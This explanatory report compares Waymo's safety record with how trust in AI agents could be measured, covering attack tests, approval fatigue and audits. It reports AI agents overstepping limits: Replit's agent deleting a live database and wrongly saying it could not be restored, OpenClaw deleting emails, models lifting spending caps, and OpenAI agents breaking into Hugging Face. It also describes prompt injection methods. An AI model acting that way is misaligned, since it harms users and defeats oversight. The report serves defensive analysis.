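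The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for little of the result. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. An independent study shows that the choice of comparison area makes a bigger difference in some cities.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small.

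Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90%. The two numbers cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the difference in comparison groups probably explains part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its cars operate and where people crash more. Waymo's choice seems fairer to its cars but depends on more modeling. Since both methods find a large overall reduction, the conclusion that the cars crash less is much more secure than any exact percentage.

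There are other limits on what the comparison establishes:

- **The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.** Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than this average does not by itself make a car safe.
- **Many of Waymo's cars were empty.** In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody inside who could have been hurt. This can't explain the similar reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.
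- **The roads were familiar.** Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.
- **Waymo's staff can help remotely.** When a car meets an unusual situation, it can ask a person for information, so the record belongs to the cars and these helpers together.

Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and even that distance would be enough only if there had been no deaths.

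### The freeway ban and the recalls

Waymo's record excludes freeways, where its cars soon had problems. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered a stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. California restricted Waymo's permit on November 11 and called its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year because of safety problems. Before the ban, it used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations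 of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Days later, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, and it was still working on a fix.

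None of this contradicts the 82%. That figure describes crashes on city streets, while these events happened on freeways and caused no known crash. A crash count also leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen not to cause a crash, such as three cars driving into a construction site. The same mistake at another site could injure someone working in the lane.

The recalls support Littlewood and Strigini's caution about repairs. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It had also updated its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights. NHTSA is now examining whether that update worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according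 to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The cars may have driven many more miles after the update than before it, so the number of incidents alone does not establish that the update failed.

### Whether trust followed the record

It is hard to find good evidence on whether the public trusts Waymo more as its record grows. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so many people are willing to ride in them, but riders may care more about price or convenience than about crash statistics. A useful survey would compare trust in Phoenix, where the service opened to the public in 2020, with trust in cities where it has just arrived.

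Single accidents have had a large effect. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that the backlash from one crash could stop the industry. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. Cruise had also failed to report its crash fully to the regulator, which gave people reason to doubt the company's honesty as well as the safety of its cars.

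In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. That standard may be unfair to Waymo, but people had more reason to react strongly to one crash by Cruise or Uber. Neither company had a published record as large as Waymo's, so people had little good evidence of safety to weigh against the crash.

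### Applying the method to agents

Agents could attempt enough tasks quickly. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gave an agent one task a week, the agent would attempt 30,000 tasks about every four hours. But the rule of three assumes that the tasks are independent, their conditions stay the same and someone notices every failure. Each of these assumptions is weaker for agents than for cars.

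When a developer updates a model, the old version's track record is only indirect evidence about the new one. Epoch AI was testing GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 and was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Waymo has the same problem with its software. It pools the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it uses separate tests to decide whether a new version is ready. An AI company with millions of tasks a week has less need to pool. It could give a new version 1% of the tasks and count failures before moving everyone over. At 1.2 million tasks a week, the new version would handle 30,000 in two and a half weeks.

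**People choose which tasks to delegate.** Suppose that 90% of delegated tasks are easy ones with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the rest are hard ones with a failure rate of 1 in 100. The overall rate is about 1 in 920, but someone who delegates only hard tasks faces a rate nine times as high. The overall rate can also get worse without any change in the agent, if people respond to a good record by handing over harder tasks. Separate counts for each type of task would solve this, but they need far more data. Supporting the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 for each of the 30 task types that Gu identified would take 900,000 tasks without a failure.

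**Some errors go unnoticed.** A car's sensors detect a crash, and the law requires the company to report it, but if an agent fails to renew an insurance policy, the user may not notice for months. If users notice only half of all failures, a record of *n* tasks with no noticed failures supports a ceiling of 6/*n* on the failure rate, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 tasks. If they notice one in ten, it takes 300,000. For popular agents, the wait for hidden errors to surface may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the number of tasks required.

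**Copies of an agent can fail together.** If a bank redesigns its payment page, every copy of the same model may misread it in the same way. In an extreme case, 30,000 tasks fall into 300 batches and all the tasks in a batch succeed or fail together, so the agent has had only 300 independent trials. A clean record then supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, rather than below 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

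Attackers change their methods to get past an agent, whereas a construction site does not change its layout to confuse Waymo's cars. A thief who finds wording that tricks an agent can use it against every copy of that agent the same day. A year without successful attacks is therefore good evidence that the attacks people tried that year did not work, but much weaker evidence about the next year, particularly if the agent now controls more money, which makes it a better target.

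Despite these problems, a track record remains the best evidence about ordinary mistakes on common tasks, where conditions change slowly and users soon notice errors. It is least informative about rare, expensive or deliberate failures, which would hurt a household most.

### What a usable record would contain

A record of an agent's work needs at least five kinds of information.

| Item | For an agent that pays bills | What goes wrong without it |
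|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | Payments each month, by type | A count of failures gives no rate |
| Failures by severity | Late fees, wrong payees and large losses, counted separately | Many small successes hide a rare disaster |
| Model version | The exact model and the software around it | An old version's record passes for a new one's |
| Conditions | Permissions, spending limits, and whether a person approved the payment | A supervised agent's record passes for that of an agent acting alone |
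| Independent counting | Outsiders check a random sample of payments | The company decides what counts as a failure |

The fourth item matters a lot for products such as ChatGPT Wallet, where users approve each purchase. If a user rejects a wrong purchase, the agent has still made an error, but a record that counts only completed purchases would omit it. Rejected purchases are the best available evidence of what the agent would do without approval.

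Suppose a company reports that one version of its agent made 630,000 payments within preset limits in a month, and that two of them each lost a customer more than $1,000. If the payments were independent and no such loss went unnoticed, the rate of large losses is below about 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Suppose also that auditors check 3,000 payments at random and find 30 errors of any size, only ten of which customers had reported. The company's count of errors is then probably about a third of the true number, though people are more likely to notice large losses than small ones.

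How companies report incidents also matters. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports on driverless cars, but these described only 977 separate incidents because two companies often reported the same one. Some companies had blacked out the entire description of a crash. The researchers recommend one record per crash, standard codes for damage and injury, and monthly mileage by place that separates driverless from supervised driving. All of these have close equivalents for agents. The most serious gap is mileage, which only Waymo publishes. Without it, IIHS says, it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash.

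AI developers can produce parts of a track record, as Anthropic did when it reported how many security test runs it had checked for break-ins. But those runs don't show how often Claude gets a customer's task wrong.

### Incident reports in aviation and AI

Aviation has a system for learning from mistakes that caused no harm. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Operators must also report accidents, which a separate government body investigates, and airlines' flight hours are public, so accident rates are easy to calculate.

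Existing AI incident databases mostly rely on what companies and journalists publish. This is true of the OECD's register and of The Machine Record, which collects cases of failures by automated systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the number of recalled cars as 3,871, taken from a press report, while Rivers gives 4,488. A register cannot settle even a simple discrepancy like this without access to the company's own data.

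NHTSA's reporting system for driverless cars falls between the two. Companies must report crashes, so it is far more complete than a collection of news stories, but they do not have to report mileage. It also covers only crashes, so a car that drives through a closed construction site without hitting anything may never appear in it.

A confidential reporting system like NASA's could be valuable for AI even though voluntary reports can't produce a failure rate. If the OpenAI team that saw agents going online without permission in May 2026 had reported it to a neutral body, the news might have reached people at OpenAI and other companies who could recognize the danger. It would work only if employees believed reporting was safe and someone read the reports quickly, because the agents broke into Hugging Face only about six weeks after the team saw them going online.

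## Agents with access to accounts: attacks, permissions and approvals

An attacker who hijacks an AI agent can use every account and tool available to it. In 2026, developers made such attacks much less likely to succeed, but they do not expect to stop all of them, so users also need limits on the damage a hijacked agent could do. Most people say they want to approve each action themselves. That protects them less than they might expect, because people stop reading the requests closely. In one large test, people approved most of the dangerous requests.

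### What an attacker gains

A thief who hijacks an agent with a bank login and an inbox can send money, write to the user's contacts in the user's name and delete the messages that would reveal the theft. The inbox may be worth more than the bank login, since many websites let people reset a password by email. A stolen chat history is less immediately useful, because the thief learns what the user typed but still has to find a way to profit from it.

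An attack can also cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If an agent pays an $80 electricity bill to the wrong company, its user loses $80. An attacker tries to take as much as the agent's access allows, so if the account holds $6,000, all of it is at risk.

### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. This is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email or web page as text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat everything else as information, which makes this behavior likely but does not guarantee it.

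Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, which includes a gardening club's newsletter. The newsletter's last line is a request for any AI assistant reading it to end with a joke about tomatoes. A robust assistant leaves the joke out of its summary, while a vulnerable one adds it, even though the user didn't ask for it and the club has no access to the user's account. If the request had been for the latest bank statement, the same weakness could have led to a theft.

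Attackers can place text where users would not expect it. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then show the customer a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme's company sells protection against such attacks.

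Criminals have started trying this too. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that the security company Sublime Security spotted on October 22. The emails went mostly to companies' financial controllers and contained instructions visible to an email-reading agent but not to a person. Such emails cost very little to send, so the campaign is evidence only that criminals think the method might work.

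An agent can leak data in this way if it has access to private information, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything has no way to pass on a bank statement, and one that only reads files its user wrote is unlikely to come across an attacker's instructions. An email assistant normally has all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can reply.

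Removing an agent's access to private data does not prevent other kinds of harm. A web page can still trick an agent with access to a payment card into buying the wrong thing.

### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for attacks range from zero to more than half, partly because testers allowed different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model was writing code in a restricted setting. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

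If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 98% of cases after 20 attempts. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was much lower, so some attacks must have failed almost every time while others succeeded easily. A user can't tell in advance which kind of attack they will face.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks on agents that were coding, using tools or operating a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results of an outside test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. In auto mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a second AI system check its actions instead of asking the user about each one.

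| Agent tested | What the figure measures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic review | Each attempt | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | Each attempt | 0% |

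The comparison between OpenAI's two models is the best evidence of progress, since both faced the same attacks. OpenAI's internal test had more favorable results, with the attack success rate falling from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt. But OpenAI both trained and tested Astra with automated attackers from the same family, so Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to how the model handles attacks it hasn't seen.

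The 0% attack success rate against Claude is uncertain. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.4%. But they were repeats of 72 scenarios, and if repeats tend to give the same result, the limit is closer to 4%. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which makes the result less conclusive. Attacks on the newer Claude models succeeded almost as rarely without auto mode (0.09%), so the resistance comes mostly from the models themselves.

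A determined expert can also find an attack that the test did not include. Willison reports that security researcher Johann Rehberger found one that, by Rehberger's account, beats auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the automatic check blocked the cleanup. Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs was measuring an average over many methods, while Rehberger was looking for one that worked, which is all a criminal needs.

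Developers do not claim to have solved the problem. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In March 2026, OpenAI compared the attacks to the social engineering of human employees (Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*). A company can't train every employee to recognize every con artist, so it also limits how much one employee can pay out. The security company Penligent similarly describes OpenAI's guidance as designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited harm.

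### Failures so far

Agents have caused serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which protects customers even when an agent ignores an instruction.

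OpenClaw, the open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, had security problems in early 2026. Security researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take control of the agent if its user opened a malicious link, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it. Koi, a security company, checked 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 were malicious. Users had installed these add-ons to make the agent more capable, which gave strangers' code access to their machines.

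In February, OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, although she had asked it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's record of the conversation and lost her instruction. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, so her earlier experience with the agent had misled her.

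In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest loss involving a hijacked AI tool. Binance says the intruders used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of its own internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

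A security expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* argued that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore weak evidence about how easily strangers can trick a household's agent, but it illustrates how an intruder in one part of a company can use an AI tool to get into others.

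Binance rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*). EconoTimes reports that the company had replaced 98% of the affected assets by October 31. A household whose agent emptied its savings would have no such reserves and would depend on a refund.

### What each protection leaves uncovered

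Narrow permissions prevent an agent from doing things its task does not require. An agent that reports bills only needs to read statements. Read-only access rules out theft by payment, but the agent could still leak the statements if it can also send messages or open web pages, since the request to open a page can include their contents and goes to whoever runs the site. Permissions are often too coarse. A service may offer access to the whole inbox or none of it, although the agent only needs messages from the electricity company.

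A spending cap limits financial losses only if the agent can't change it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted the spending caps (PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026)). A cap enforced by a bank or card network is therefore more reliable than one in the agent's instructions or in settings it can edit.

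How a spending limit is set also matters. A cap of $50 per payment with no monthly cap still allows 20 payments of $50 in an hour. A cap of $200 a month for each of ten companies allows $2,000 a month in total. Spending caps don't prevent an agent from emailing medical records to a stranger. Small caps protect each household better than they deter thieves, because an attack that takes $20 from each of 100,000 people still yields $2 million.

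In Forrester's April survey of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada, three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying by itself, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Some may doubt that the limits would hold, which is reasonable given the Cornell Tech and Yale result. Others may worry about getting the wrong product, which a spending limit doesn't prevent.

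Separate accounts reduce what an agent can reach. A user can give it a prepaid card with $100 on it and an email address that receives only bills. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then steal only the $100 and the bills. But the agent becomes less useful, because it can't find an invoice that went to the main inbox. Users may also forward more and more information to it for convenience, which undoes the separation without changing the agent's permissions.

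A preview is useful only if it shows what the agent will actually do. Anthropic's staff once told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers, and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). A preview could have revealed the mistake if it gave the job's name and owner instead of repeating "cancel your job". If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the agent's summary may also be false, as with the phishing message in the bunq test. The bank or email service should therefore produce the preview from the payment or message it is about to send.

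Undo works well for files and databases with backups, less well for payments, and not at all for information that a stranger has already read. A delay can make more actions reversible. If a bank holds an agent's payment to a new payee for 24 hours, a customer who notices in time can cancel it. Lemkin's case is a reason to keep the undo function outside the agent's control and to let users find it without asking the agent.

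### Confirming only important actions

An agent can also limit its requests for approval to actions that matter. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested the models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. These figures from its system card show how often something went wrong.

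| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented four-fifths of the older model's unauthorized transactions. It helped Astra much less and did not reduce Astra's data leaks at all. One possible reason is that an agent easily recognizes a purchase as something to ask about, but may not recognize that sharing a particular file is a leak. OpenAI deliberately made the tests difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Still, an agent should not be the only safeguard on a savings account if it makes an unauthorized transaction in 4% of difficult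 cases despite instructions to ask first. A bank can require confirmation of every payment to a new payee, whether or not the agent asks.

### Whether people catch errors when they approve every step

The review of each action that most Americans told YouGov they wanted helps only if people notice when something is wrong.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 participants and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and fairly weak model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could correct each action as the agent carried it out, one could do both and one could do neither. The researchers then asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and counted the answer as calibrated if the participant trusted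 a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Agent's original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan: no involvement / both kinds | Correct result: no involvement / both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% / 27% | 0% / 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 21% / 17% | 78% / 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 10% / 7% | 44% / 52% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% / 90% | 95% / 82% |
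| Book flights | Correct | 87% / 82% | 98% / 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% / 75% | 6% / 22% |
| Average | | 51% / 50% | 54% / 56% |

Participants trusted most plans, whether or not they were correct. Involving them in planning and execution left average calibration at about 50% and did not significantly improve the average result. It did help in some cases, such as when participants who could correct actions noticed that the agent had chosen the wrong itinerary for the trip. But participants who could edit plans made some good ones worse, and correct results for the alarm task fell significantly. Involvement also increased mental load.

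The currency task is the clearest example of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the software could carry out only one action per step. The agent always failed unless the plan was changed, yet 89% of participants with no involvement trusted the plan. About half of them still thought the result was correct after seeing it.

The measure is too harsh for the credit card task, where the agent succeeded 78% of the time despite a flawed plan, so trusting it was reasonable. Participants were also doing someone else's errands and earned a bonus of only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. They might have checked the agent's work more carefully if their own money had been at risk. Current agents would probably avoid most of these errors, but a missing detail in a plausible plan is still hard to spot.

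In a larger test of approvals by Anthropic, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If a user caught 13.6% of an agent's mistakes, spending $3 worth of time to check a $500 flight booking would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than 4% of bookings wrong.

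Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers prefer agents that stop less often. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Both are reasons to doubt the exact figure, but the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, since the testers had little at stake early in the session too.

Earlier research on automation found the same tendency. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects both experts and beginners, and persists despite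 simple practice. A programmer approving an agent's commands in the middle of a project is in much the same position, and the problem is worse when the agent is nearly always right.

### Earned trust or fatigue

People let an agent act without approval more often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

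Anthropic interprets this as a "steady accumulation of trust", in which experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. Some of its other data support this. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Across a wider sample of agents built on Claude, only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, so giving up approvals may often have been reasonable.

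But the rise with experience does not prove that individual users came to trust the agent more. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, leaving those who were happy with autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that approval was the default setting, so some users may have needed time to change it. The extra interruptions are also ambiguous, because users who don't approve each action can't reject a bad one beforehand and have to interrupt the agent instead.

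Anthropic found that, in the wider sample, a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If people were matching their supervision to the risk, they would supervise difficult work more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. The first explanation is closer to fatigue than to earned trust.

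High approval rates are weak evidence of fatigue, though they are often cited as proof of it. Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests in an earlier count and 97% in the August 2026 one, but if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, rightly says the picture is more nuanced than nobody reviewing anything. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do push back when a request concerns the direction of the work rather than a single command.

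The test with planted commands is better evidence because it measured whether people noticed danger. Testers became less careful within one session, and 50 harmless requests are far too few to justify approving an obviously dangerous one. Fatigue therefore explains much of the careless approval. Earned trust may still explain why some people turn approvals off. Those who had already stopped reading the requests might lose little by doing so, as long as other protections replace the approvals.

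Even well-earned trust in an agent is mostly based on its record of ordinary mistakes, since a programmer may go 750 sessions without encountering a prompt injection attack. The programmer's files also usually have backups, while a household's payments and emails are harder to take back.

Automatic checks can replace many approvals, but they also make mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" some work, the check treated this as permission to overwrite the work's history.

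Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Fewer approval requests should help them pay attention, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who approved only flagged messages noticed leaks at least as often as those who approved everything. But testers in the Claude Code study missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing requests is probably not enough, and the requests also have to be easy to judge. Most people can tell whether they meant to send $6,000 to someone they have never paid, but far fewer can judge a line of code.

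## Independent checks, legal liability and insurance

Airline passengers know almost nothing about how their airline maintains its aircraft, and they don't need to. Regulators approve the designs and license the mechanics, government investigators publish the causes of crashes, and airlines have to compensate injured passengers. Similarly, U.S. federal law limits a cardholder's loss to $50 if a thief uses their credit card, so people can use a card without studying the bank's security.

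Similar guarantees for AI agents would be valuable, especially because people catch few of an agent's errors themselves. As of December 2026, most of these guarantees do not exist. Outsiders have examined AI companies largely on terms the companies agreed to, reporting laws mainly cover the most serious incidents, and a household whose agent pays the wrong account will probably bear the loss.

### What makes an audit informative

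An audit is informative only if a careless company is less likely to pass it than a careful one. Suppose 95% of careful companies would pass, and an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 30% of careless companies would also pass, a pass raises the probability that the company is careful from 50% to 76%. If 90% of careless companies would pass, the probability rises to only 51%, although the certificate may look the same.

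*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. These auditors need good access, independence, a stated standard and freedom to publish, and the audits need to be repeated regularly.

An auditor who sees only what a company publishes can't check what it left out. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a single system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. No one currently achieves more than the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible, so no current audit can rule out that the company misled its auditors.

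The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. An auditor who depends on an AI company for the next contract has the same reason to be lenient, though AI companies are very different from factories.

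When the standard is stated, readers know what passing means, and a company can't choose the measure after seeing the results. Checkers need freedom to publish because a company that can suppress bad reports will appear to pass every time. Checks also need to be repeated because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

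### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, carried out an investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It passes only some of these tests. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the terms of the investigation, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets them out in detail.

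| Test | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Access | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 agent transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but no use of the main model involved |
| Independence | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Stated standard | Seven agreed questions, with no criteria for passing or failing |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms |
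| Repetition | A single investigation of one incident |

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. This is to OpenAI's credit, but an investigation on the original terms would have relied on a small sample chosen by the company under investigation.

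The free credits were for analyzing the data, so they created less of a conflict of interest than a fee would have. A bigger problem is that the investigators used them on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had little choice, because no human team could have read so much material in six days.

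The most serious limitation was the agreement's narrow scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. They could therefore establish a lot about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI is careful, which is what a customer would want to know.

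Redaction seems to have done less damage. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Even an unpaid evaluator needs companies to grant it access again, and METR says it depends on good relations with them. It admits that the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

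Critics asked why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI had limited the scope, according to Fortune (2026). METR itself had called for a much more extensive investigation in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for the causes of the behavior. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

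Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents (Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). That board can demand documents and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. For AI, the evidence to preserve would include the model itself, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They would limit the new body's investigations to serious incidents and protect some confidential information.

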